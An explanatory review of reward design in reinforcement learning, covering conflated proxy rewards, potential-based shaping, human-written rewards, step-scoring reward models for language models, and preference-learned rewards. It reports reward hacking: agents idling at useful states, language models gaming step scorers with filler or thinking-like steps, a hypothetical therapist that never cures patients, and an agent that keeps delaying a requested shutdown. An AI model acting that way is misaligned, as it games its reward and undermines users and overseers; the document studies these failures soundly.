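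The corridor with laps has both properties only to a mild degree, because the agent can reach Goal on every fifth step. If the designer gives the reward of 10 for being on Goal, the relative values from start to Goal are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A conflated proxy then gives 6β per step for staying on B and 2 + 2β per step for doing laps. Staying gives more reward only if β exceeds 0.5, about four times the threshold in the three-state example. The agent would also stop on B rather than the key tile, because B is closer to Goal and has a higher value.

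### How far the result reaches

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues leave a theorem about other environments with the two properties to future work, so their claim that the properties cause trouble there too rests on the intuition behind the example and on a few cases. The cases with trained agents come from other researchers' video game experiments.

The definition of conflation is another limit. Marklund and colleagues say that it is probably too restrictive to hold in real settings. With three states, one number describes the proxy up to scale and shift. This number is the ratio of the instrumental goal's reward to the terminal goal's, with both measured from the common state's reward. It is −0.05 for the true reward and 0.89 for the value function. Any proxy in between counts as some degree of conflation, so even an innocent overestimate fits the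 definition. But in an environment with 100 states, 98 numbers remain, and a single β would have to account for all of them. Hand-written or learned rewards will almost never fit that pattern exactly.

This makes the theorem hard to apply directly, but the underlying problem is no less likely. Lemma 4 requires only an instrumental goal with too high a reward, and a proxy could give one useful state too much reward without following the formula elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues expect anticipated reward to heavily influence learned rewards in practice, and they prove that in an idealised case the learned reward is the value function. They don't yet have a way to measure looser kinds of conflation.

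The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises the average proxy reward exactly. Real agents make mistakes, but small mistakes don't raise the true reward much. Suppose an agent always moves when in the common state, and leaves the instrumental goal by accident once in 100 steps on average. A lap then takes 116 steps and earns 20 − 100 = −80, so the true average reward is about −0.69. An agent would have to leave the instrumental goal far more often to do well.

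The result doesn't depend on using the average reward either. With the same proxies but discounted future rewards, the threshold for β rises from 0.126 to 0.136 at a discount factor of 0.99, and to 0.224 at 0.9. As in the corridor, a less patient agent is harder to trap, but the threshold changes little unless the agent is quite impatient.

An agent that has had little training may not yet have found the policy that exploits an error in its reward, in which case more training makes the outcome worse. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used comparisons between pairs of runs to correct faulty rewards, then trained new agents on the corrected rewards. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, the new agents did almost as well as possible at first, but got worse when training went on for much longer than it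 had during the correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't trace this decline to conflation, so it supports only the general point that a reward can look sound until an agent optimises it harder.

### A therapist who never finishes

Marklund and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of how the problem could arise in practice. In one, a company trains an AI therapist to treat obsessive compulsive disorder, which leads people to wash their hands or check locks again and again. Human therapists often use exposure therapy, in which they expose the patient to a thought that triggers the compulsion and ask the patient to resist the urge, perhaps for only a minute at first and then for longer.

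The company learns a reward function from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. This function probably rewards short periods of abstaining, because they are steps towards a cure. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the therapist's reward stops. The policy with the highest proxy reward may then be to bring about short periods of abstaining over and over, without building up to the longer ones that a cure requires.

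Whether this happens depends on how the company counts the reward. Suppose the therapist earns 1 for each session in which the patient abstains briefly and 50 for a cure, and that a cure takes 12 sessions. Curing the patient then earns 62. Repeating the first exercise earns more than that only after 62 sessions, so a therapist that maximises its reward over 20 sessions would cure the patient. A therapist with a waiting list would also cure its patients, because if a new patient replaces each cured one, curing earns about 5.2 per session and repeating the exercise earns 1. The example works only if the therapist plans far ahead and a cure ends its rewards, or at least interrupts them for a long time.

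Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning company would notice the behaviour and fix it. But they worry that the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need another fix, and they would prefer a method that doesn't rely on catching each fault separately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly address this by automating the repairs. Their method compares the trained agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that loses the comparison. In the three-state model, it would compare an agent that stays at the instrumental goal with one that does laps, then lower the reward at the instrumental goal. However, they simulated the human judgments using the true reward. If real people favoured runs that ended in a promising position, their judgments could reintroduce the conflation.

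### Staying on in order to shut down

The other hypothetical example is the agent whose user wants it to shut down. Suppose shutting down means saving files, closing programs and switching off, and the agent can reopen a program and close it again. With a correct reward for being off, the agent would go through these steps once, but a conflated reward also rewards it each time it closes a program, so it may keep reopening and closing programs.

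The coffee robot serves its user by staying on, but in the three-state example staying on defeats the user's only goal. The coffee robot also has a reason to avoid its off switch, while the three-state agent keeps starting to shut down and may look cooperative to someone who watches only part of the process.

The proxy rewards the second agent for steps towards shutdown and gives it nothing for merely being on. The error has made approaching shutdown an end for this agent, but staying on is still a means, because the agent has to be on to approach shutdown. Marklund and colleagues describe the agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, which is not quite accurate.

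Marklund and colleagues do not work this example out in their model, and it fits only if the reward for shutting down arrives once, as it would if shutdown ended the run. In the model, the agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends there. If that also applied to being off, an agent that shut down would collect the full reward at every step from then on, so it would have no reason to delay shutdown to collect the smaller reward for nearly shutting down.

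## Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

The method that Ng and colleagues proposed starts with a score for each state, which they call its potential and write as φ. On every move the agent receives, on top of the true reward,

extra reward = discount factor × φ(next state) − φ(present state)

The designer can choose any scores. Suppose K in the corridor has a score of 2 and every other tile has 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains 1.8 when it enters K and loses 2 when it leaves in either direction. If it goes from K to A and back, it loses 2 on the first move and gains 1.8 on the second, which is worth 1.62 after discounting. The agent therefore loses 0.38 on the round trip. For any score φ on K, the loss is 0.19φ.

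An agent heading for Goal must eventually leave K for good and take a penalty of 2. The round trip delays that penalty by two moves, so discounting shrinks it by 0.38, which exactly offsets the loss from the trip. The extra rewards add up to −2 whatever the agent does from K, so only the true reward affects its choice.

| Plan, starting on K | True reward only | With a bonus of 2 for each entry to K | With a potential of 2 on K |
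|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to Goal | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Visit A, return, then walk to Goal | 7.29 | 9.09 | 5.29 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 9.47 | −2 |
| Stand on K forever | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The last column is the first column minus 2, so the plans keep their order.

### Why the extra reward cancels

The same thing happens in any environment. Write γ for the discount factor and suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The extra reward for the first move is γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀). The second move's extra reward counts for γ times as much, because it comes one move later, so it adds γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁). The γφ(s₁) gained on the first move disappears on the second. Every later score cancels in the same way, which leaves

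total extra reward = γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

In an endless run with a discount factor below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The sum is therefore the same for every possible run from that state, even when outcomes are random. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

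Ng and colleagues derive this result from the Bellman equation. Subtracting the potential φ from every state's optimal value gives values that satisfy the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so these are the optimal values under shaping.

This suggests using the optimal value as the potential φ, which makes the new optimal value 0 everywhere. In the corridor, every move to the right then earns exactly 0, staying on K earns −0.9, and stepping back from K to A earns −1.71. An agent that looked only one move ahead would walk straight to Goal. A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train the agent, but Ng and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate of them makes a good potential.

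They also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. For example, the once-only bonus for the key is harmless on the original map, but it can make the agent take a detour on the map with a passage from A to B. With a potential on K instead, the agent takes the passage however high the potential is.

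Small departures from the formula can also change the best policy. Suppose the designer leaves out the discount factor and pays the plain change in score, with φ = 10 on K, while the agent still discounts at 0.9. The agent loses nothing by standing on K but loses 10 by leaving, and the walk to Goal is worth only 9, so its best plan is to stay forever. With the correct formula, it loses 1 for every step it stands on K, and over an endless stay those discounted losses add up to the same 10 it would lose by leaving.

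### Scores where a run stops

The cancellation leaves a second term, γⁿφ(sₙ), when a run ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this term can change the best policy if different policies end in different states. In his example, an agent chooses between two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent's current state has a potential of 0, so the good exit earns 100 + 10γ and the worthless exit earns 1,000γ. The agent prefers the worthless exit at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

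The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last move, but the potentials of the states just before the exits could still cause the same distortion.

This is easy to overlook when there is a time limit, because a run can then stop in any state. Suppose the corridor has no discount, a limit of 100 moves and a potential of 12 on K. An agent that walks to K and waits there until time runs out collects 12, while one that walks to Goal collects 10. If the designer counts K's potential as zero on the final move, the waiting agent loses the 12 and ends with nothing. K can keep its potential of 12 in runs that only pass through it.

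### Two experiments on grids

Ng and colleagues tested the method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise sent the agent in a random direction.

An agent that tries to approach the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so Ng and colleagues estimated the value of each square as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. Used as a potential, this estimate adds 1.25 to the agent's reward for each square it moves closer and subtracts 1.25 for each square it moves away. Away from the walls, an attempt to approach the goal earns −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average, and an attempt to move away earns −2. Without shaping, both attempts earn −1, and the agent can tell them apart only after it has reached the goal and learned backwards from there. Ng and colleagues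 also tried half the estimate, which changes the average rewards to −0.5 and −1.5.

In the second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. This is the corridor with more keys, and the state had to record which flags the agent already held. If n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal, the potential was

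φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next target. With t fixed at 40, the potential starts at −36, rises by 8 with each flag, and rises by another 4 to reach zero at the goal. The agent therefore receives 36 in extra reward over any complete run, regardless of length or route.

Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. With a subgoal-based potential, a designer can reward an agent for reaching an instrumental goal, as long as that reward cancels out of the total by the end.

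### Levels and differences

In the three-state model of Marklund and colleagues, rewarding the agent with the optimal values leads to the worst possible result, but the same values guide it well when used as a potential. The model uses the average reward, so the formula has no discount factor and the extra reward is the change in value.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values are 0 in the common state, 16.76 at the instrumental goal and 18.88 at the terminal goal. An agent that moves from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal loses 1 in reward and gains 2.12 in value, for a total of 1.12. When it returns from the terminal goal to the common state, it receives a reward of 20 and loses 18.88 in value, for a total of 1.12 again. In the common state, the move action has a one in fifteen chance of raising the value by 16.76, an average gain of 1.12.

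| State and action | True reward | Value paid as reward | True reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, move | 0 | 0 | 1.12 on average |
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal, move | −1 | 16.76 | 1.12 |
| Instrumental goal, stay | −1 | 16.76 | −1 |
| Terminal goal, either action | 20 | 18.88 | 1.12 |

The best possible average reward, 1.12, appears in every row where the agent acts correctly because the last column comes from rearranging the equation for relative values.

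*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of simulated locomotion, makes the same distinction in practical terms. Direct shaping rewards the agent at every step for the current level of a score, so the agent collects more reward the longer it stays in a useful state. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for improving the score, so it receives the reward once, when it reaches the useful state, and loses it on leaving.

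Changes in value add up to zero around any loop, so an agent rewarded only for them would have no reason to prefer one policy to another over the long run. The agent therefore still needs the true reward to define its goal.

The theorem does not guarantee how soon an agent will find the best policy, and a bad potential can delay it for a long time. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a potential of 1,000, laps still average 1.12 and staying at that goal still averages −1. But the agent now loses about 982 when it moves on, and it recovers this only on later visits. A learner that has not yet connected the loss with those later gains may stay put for a long time.

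Many learning programs estimate how much each action is worth in each state and correct those estimates as rewards arrive. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a program trained with potential-based shaping makes the same corrections as one that receives no extra reward but has the potential added to its initial estimates. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, the two programs are indistinguishable by their behaviour.

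A designer who gives K a potential is therefore giving the agent an initial estimate of how useful the key is. If the designer later unlocks the door, the agent can correct that estimate through experience. A plain bonus makes the key rewarding in itself, which experience will not change.

### When a reward for the means helps

An agent with a short life and an imperfect learning method may never find the best policy. Its designer may care less about preserving that policy than about how well the agent does while learning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat reward design as a search problem. They separate fitness, which measures how well an agent's life has gone, from the reward that the agent learns from. The best reward for a particular learner is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the learner might face, whether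 or not it resembles fitness.

Their main example is a gridworld of 36 squares with internal walls. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step it is not hungry, and a meal satisfies it for only one step. It can't eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, so it is only a means to eating.

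Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Agents learned by trial and error over lives of 75,000 steps. A reward that copied fitness, with a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that an agent with this reward explores too little, because without negative rewards the actions it has already tried never look worse than the ones it hasn't.

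The best reward function found gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry agent therefore gets slightly more reward if it is not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalized thirst in a hungry agent.

Fitness peaked when a hungry agent lost 0.04 more per step for being thirsty, and only a narrow range around that figure gave an advantage. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent spent much more of its life free of thirst but gained little fitness. The best reward avoids this problem because it is negative in both hungry states. An agent that stays by the water loses 0.01 on most steps and can earn a positive reward only by eating.

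These results are the strongest argument for rewarding a means, but the reward helps because the agent is limited. An agent that could work out the best policy from the map would gain nothing from a reward for drinking, since it would already drink to increase its fitness.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) apply the same idea to animals. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Exploration helps animals find food and escape danger, but the evidence suggests that they don't learn to explore from those benefits. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn its benefits. The chance to explore also stays appealing without being paired with food, unlike a signal that an animal has learned to associate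 with food, which loses its appeal unless food keeps following it.

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards for ends and rewards for means. Rewarded behaviours differ in how directly they contribute to evolutionary success, and eating just contributes more directly than play does.

### Thirty people write a reward

Evolution and exhaustive search can try thousands of rewards and keep the best, while people usually try a handful. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used the hungry-thirsty world to study how well people design rewards, and how well a reward that succeeds with one learner works for another.

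They first ran their own search over 5,196 reward functions, with runs of 200 steps. The functions' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. One function earned at least 86,000 points in total over training at the lower discount factor, but at most about 20,000 at the higher one. A reward that suits one limited learner may therefore not suit others.

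Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning from four American research universities, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four reward numbers while explaining their reasoning aloud. They received $40, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, wherever the food and water were.

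Any of the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97 per cent of the participants added something to it. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its performance with that of the best policy for the simple reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards passed this test. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of the participants had written a reward that failed to describe the task.

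Two of the failures look reasonable beside the reward that Singh and colleagues found.

| State of the agent | Simple task reward | Best reward found by Singh and colleagues | Participant 23 | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

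Under Participant 25's reward, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink forever. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The walk to the food earns at most 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, if the agent doesn't become thirsty on the way. The agent then earns about 10 by eating for about ten steps before thirst returns, and loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. The round trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, while staying by the water earns 0.3 on nearly every step.

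Participant 23's reward fails only when food and water are far apart. During the session, this participant warned that if the agent got a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, it would stay at the water collecting that reward instead of looking for food, but the submitted reward still gave 0.5 for that state.

Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by ranking the four states from worst to best, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues regard this as the main cause of the faulty rewards. The rankings were sensible, since being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both hungry and thirsty. But the participants used them to set reward levels, which the agent could then collect at every step.

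The study is a limited guide to professional practice because it covers one small gridworld and an hour is a short time. Letting participants set only a number for each state also made the mistake easier. They could not have rewarded the agent for quenching its thirst and penalized it when thirst returned, as a potential would. The errors are still striking because participants didn't need to reward drinking at all.

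### Scoring the steps of a solution

When a language model writes a long solution and gets the answer wrong, a score for the answer alone does not show which step was wrong. Many developers therefore use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this score as an estimate of the probability that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. It says Lightman and colleagues showed that feedback on steps can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning. It also warns that if the scorer rewards steps for looking plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

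If training adds up the scores for each step, the total depends on the number of steps as well as their quality, even when the scorer is accurate. Ten steps that each score 0.9 total 9, while a one-step solution with the same score totals 0.9, so the model gains by adding steps. The textbook instead uses the logarithm of the probability, which is never positive. Ten such steps then total about −1.05 and one step about −0.11, so the model gains by leaving steps out.

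*Stop Summation* (2025) reports what language models did when trained on step scores. In one case, the scorer gave much higher scores to steps with certain patterns, such as those that looked like thinking, and the model came to favour them. In another, the model learned to write its whole answer as a single step, because the baseline that training subtracted from the scores penalised responses with more steps. In a third, it wrote meaningless steps without any solution. The scorer reads from left to right, so the high scores it gave these steps did not take into account that nothing followed them.

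The paper's main fix is to set the value of a step to the lowest score from that point on, instead of the sum of the scores. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, their sum is 2.9, and a fifth step of well-written filler could raise it to 3.8. The minimum stays at 0.3 however much filler the model adds. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, identifies summing as a primary cause of this kind of gaming and reports that using the minimum substantially reduces it.

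A model can still raise the minimum by leaving out weak steps, since an answer with almost no content has few steps that could score badly. *Stop Summation* therefore adds a reward for something a program can verify, such as a correct final answer. This again rewards the end itself, but the balance between this reward and the step rewards still matters. One run with a 7-billion-parameter model used doubled step rewards and collapsed at training step 365, with both reward and accuracy falling sharply.

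*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models on step scores alone, with no reward for the answer, and separately measured how many problems they solved. The scores became almost perfect while accuracy stayed flat, and the paper attributes 43 per cent of the gain in reward to style. This failure differs from the looping in the corridor, where the agent did reach the key every time it earned the bonus. These models earned high scores for steps that had not improved their reasoning.

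Rewarding changes in the chance of success would apply Ng and colleagues' method to reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists two methods that partly do this. PUM trains a utility model on the gain from a prefix, which is the part of a solution written so far. Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code, makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the program runs. A failing program therefore gets no reward for its steps, although a working program can still get more if its steps score better.

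Suppose we apply the full method, and an estimator puts the chance of a correct answer at 0.4 before the model begins. The first step raises it to 0.6, the second is filler and leaves it unchanged, and the third raises it to 0.9. Without discounting, the three steps earn 0.2, 0 and 0.3. Grześ's condition requires the potential to fall to zero when the solution ends, so the model loses 0.9. It also receives 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The total is 0.6 for a correct answer and −0.4 for a wrong one, regardless of how many steps the model took or how badly the estimator judged them.

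If the developers leave out that final deduction and give no reward for the answer, the changes add up to the last estimate minus the first. The model then receives a reward of 0.5 for reaching a high estimated chance of success, even if its answer is wrong.

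## Rewards learned from human choices

Designers who cannot write down a good reward can try to learn one from people. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program fits a reward function to them, and an agent trains on that function. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have used versions of it to train chatbots and game-playing agents.

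The program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. In the standard model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people compare the total reward within each clip. They are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives a probability:

chance of choosing clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is clip 1's total minus clip 2's, and e is about 2.718. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, 2 to 88 per cent and 4 to 98 per cent. The program adjusts its estimated rewards until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible.

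### Two clips that never reach the treasure

Van Roy illustrates the flaw in this model with a robot on a grid. The person wants it to reach treasure in the top right corner, so the reward is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One clip shows the robot moving towards the corner, another shows it moving away, and neither shows it reaching the treasure. The rewards in each clip add up to 0, so the standard model predicts that people will choose between the clips at random. Real people would probably pick the one in which the robot gets closer.

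The model can also rank the wrong clip higher. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape reduces the second clip's total, while the crash would come after the first clip ends.

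Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different score for each clip:

score = total reward before the last state + value of the last state

They call this the bootstrapped return. The value is the person's estimate of what will follow, whether or not it is correct. The same formula as before converts the difference in scores into the chance of choosing a clip.

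In one example, each step slightly reduces the robot's reward, and a person compares a clip of the robot taking one step to the left with a two-step clip. The standard model predicts that the person will prefer the shorter clip because it loses less reward. But someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will prefer the longer clip, while someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the shorter one. Both people want the same thing but have different beliefs about how to get it.

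### Why the standard method learns value

Suppose people choose in this way, but the program assumes that they compare total reward. In the corridor with laps, the relative values from start to Goal are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 if the agent is rewarded for being on Goal. A person watches two one-move clips that begin on A, one ending on K and the other on start. Neither clip earns any reward, but K's value is 4 higher than start's, so the person chooses the first clip 98 per cent of the time. The program can fit these choices only by giving K a reward 4 higher than start's.

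Comparisons from the other tiles work the same way, and the program treats all five values as rewards. This is complete conflation, so an agent trained on these rewards stops on B, one tile short of Goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove this in general as their Theorem 2. The proof requires each clip to show a single move and both clips in a pair to begin in the same state. The person's two scores then include the same reward for that starting state, so they differ only by the values of the states where the clips end. The program's totals also differ only by the learned rewards of those two end states. With unlimited data, the program matches the choice probabilities exactly, so the differences in learned reward equal the differences in value. If the comparisons link every state to every other, directly or through a chain, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

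Their Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state model, assuming that the person's values are the optimal ones. The learned reward then conflates means and ends completely, and the agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/15, the method fails when M is above about 1.08. Each lap carries a penalty of 1, so the terminal goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, and the method fails in almost all of those cases. Even with ε = 1/2, an M of 2.34 is enough to make it fail.

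Both theorems assume unlimited data, but the agent can be trapped without it. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a person would choose staying in the common state over reaching the instrumental goal about once in 19 million comparisons. No real dataset would be large enough to measure so strong a preference. But if the program learns the correct difference in reward between the two goals, the agent is trapped once the instrumental goal's learned reward exceeds the common state's by more than 0.14. The program would infer a difference that large from someone who chose the instrumental goal over the common state 54 per cent of the time.

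Longer clips show more of the consequences. Suppose the person compares a clip of an agent waiting at the instrumental goal with one of an agent waiting in the common state. Each move at the instrumental goal lowers the total reward by 1, but ending there is worth 16.76 more. The person prefers the clip at the instrumental goal if the clips last up to 16 moves, and the other if they last 17 or more. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, the preference changes only after 979 moves.

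Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, and that severe misalignment still follows. But they prove the result only for single moves, and the waiting example suggests that the outcome depends on how long the clips are relative to the time needed to reach the goal.

### The agent at the top of the ladder

The best-known case with trained agents is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game scores. The agents first imitated an expert's demonstrations, then trained on a reward learned from comparisons between clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The fullest version of the experiment used 6,800 comparisons.

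In one of the games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key needed to complete the level. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained on the learned reward that stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game and all further reward, while there is no limit on how long the agent can stay on the ladder. The same two conditions made the three-state model fragile.

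In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward function also gave reward for almost catching him, which they regard as a separate problem from conflation. Ibarz and colleagues found that learning from choices made the agent perform much worse in this game than imitation alone, unless they also used the demonstrations to create comparisons.

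People's anticipation may not have caused the ladder problem. In most of the experiments, a program made the choices by comparing the true game rewards in the two clips, as the standard model assumes. If that program also judged the ladder clips, the learned reward must have gone wrong for another reason. For example, the network might have confused screens that come shortly before a reward with screens that earn one.

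Marklund and colleagues do not say who or what made the choices. Van Roy says people did and credits the result to Christiano and colleagues, but Ibarz and colleagues list *Montezuma's Revenge* among the games they added to that earlier work. Their human annotators were contractors told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, which should have discouraged them from looking ahead.

Ibarz and colleagues also found that agents persistently exploited a learned reward only after the researchers stopped collecting new choices. If feedback continues during training, annotators can see an agent idling on a ladder and choose other behavior over it. The case is therefore good evidence that a learned reward can keep an agent stuck in a useful state, but weaker evidence about why this happens.

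### Praise for good moves

In another line of research, people reward or punish an agent directly. According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people often use such feedback to show how good an action is compared with the best one available. An agent that treats this feedback as reward may learn to remain in states that give no true reward. Ho and colleagues titled their 2019 follow-up *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

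Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for each move to the right and −0.5 for each move to the left. This is clear and correct as advice, but if it is used as reward, an agent can go back and forth between A and K forever, gaining 0.5 on each round trip.

A different scale would avoid this problem. Knox and colleagues (2022) assume that people judge a clip by its regret, which is the total value the agent loses by not making the best available moves. In one example, every step has a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps, so both have a total reward of −2. One agent makes the best moves, towards its goal, and has a regret of 0. The other moves away and has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The standard model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the first agent.

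A move's optimal advantage is its regret with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the best move and negative for any worse one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes that they compare total reward. The program then learns the optimal advantage. An agent that treats it as reward still behaves correctly, because the optimal advantage is the same as the reward that potential-based shaping produces when the potential is the optimal value.

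The choices can be identical even though this result seems to contradict Theorem 2. When outcomes are certain and both clips begin in the same state, the clips differ by the same amount in regret as in bootstrapped return with optimal values. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues' program attaches rewards to states, while Knox and colleagues' attaches them to moves.

| Move in the corridor with laps | Learned reward if attached to the tile reached | Learned reward if attached to the move |
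|---|---|---|
| K to B | 6 | 0 |
| Stay on K | 4 | −2 |
| K to A | 2 | −4 |
| B to Goal | 8 | 0 |
| Stay on B | 6 | −2 |
| B to K | 4 | −4 |

The differences in reward between moves that begin on the same tile are the same in both columns, so both columns fit the person's choices equally well. But an agent trained on the tile rewards collects 6 per step by staying on B, while one trained on the move rewards loses 2 per step there. A reward that depends only on the tile cannot make reaching B good and staying there bad. The reward model that Ibarz and colleagues used had a similar limitation, because it took the game screen as input but not the agent's action.

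### When the advantage is only approximate

A learned advantage is never exact, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot detect an error that adds the same number to every move's reward. Such an error changes both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. It is harmless in an endless task, but in a task that can end, it changes the agent's incentive to keep going.

In the original corridor with a penalty of 1 per step, for example, the advantage is 0 for moving right, −1 for staying and −2 for moving left. If the program adds 1.5 to each, staying earns 0.5 per step and the agent never finishes. If it subtracts 5 from each, an agent on A gets a total of −15 for going to Goal. Jumping into the pit beside A ends the run at once with a total of −13, so the agent jumps.

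Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, varying the number of simulated choices (10, 100 or 1,000), the clip length (one or two moves), and whether the chooser made random errors. In each run, one agent treated the learned advantage as reward and planned ahead, while another simply made the highest-scoring move. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they correctly predicted which agent would do better by checking whether any loop had a positive total learned reward. An agent that plans ahead will follow such a loop forever, which helps if the task is best left unfinished and hurts otherwise.

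Marklund and colleagues summarise these tests as showing that agents do poorly with an approximate advantage, but Knox and colleagues call the error "not ruinous" on average. Knox and colleagues recommend including clips that continue after a run has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. In 30 larger gridworlds, this brought the learned advantage of the best moves closer to 0, but not to 0. Their choosers were simulated and always judged by regret, so the tests measure the harm from misreading regret, not how often real people judge by it.

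The mistake may also do little harm to chatbots. Knox and colleagues point out that developers often train a language model as if each reply were a separate task, with no later rewards to consider. The model then learns to give the reply with the highest score, which is the right way to use an advantage. The mistake could cause problems again if developers added up these scores over a long conversation.

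### How people actually choose

In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues collected choices from people who had learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted those choices better than total reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies. Because every move in the game had a fixed outcome, the study could not distinguish whether people were judging decisions or their results. It therefore also gives some support to the bootstrapped return, at least when people know the environment well.

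People can also change how they choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the rewards in the delivery game and then tried to steer their choices. In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each group that saw a number chose more in line with it than the control group did, although nobody told them to use it.

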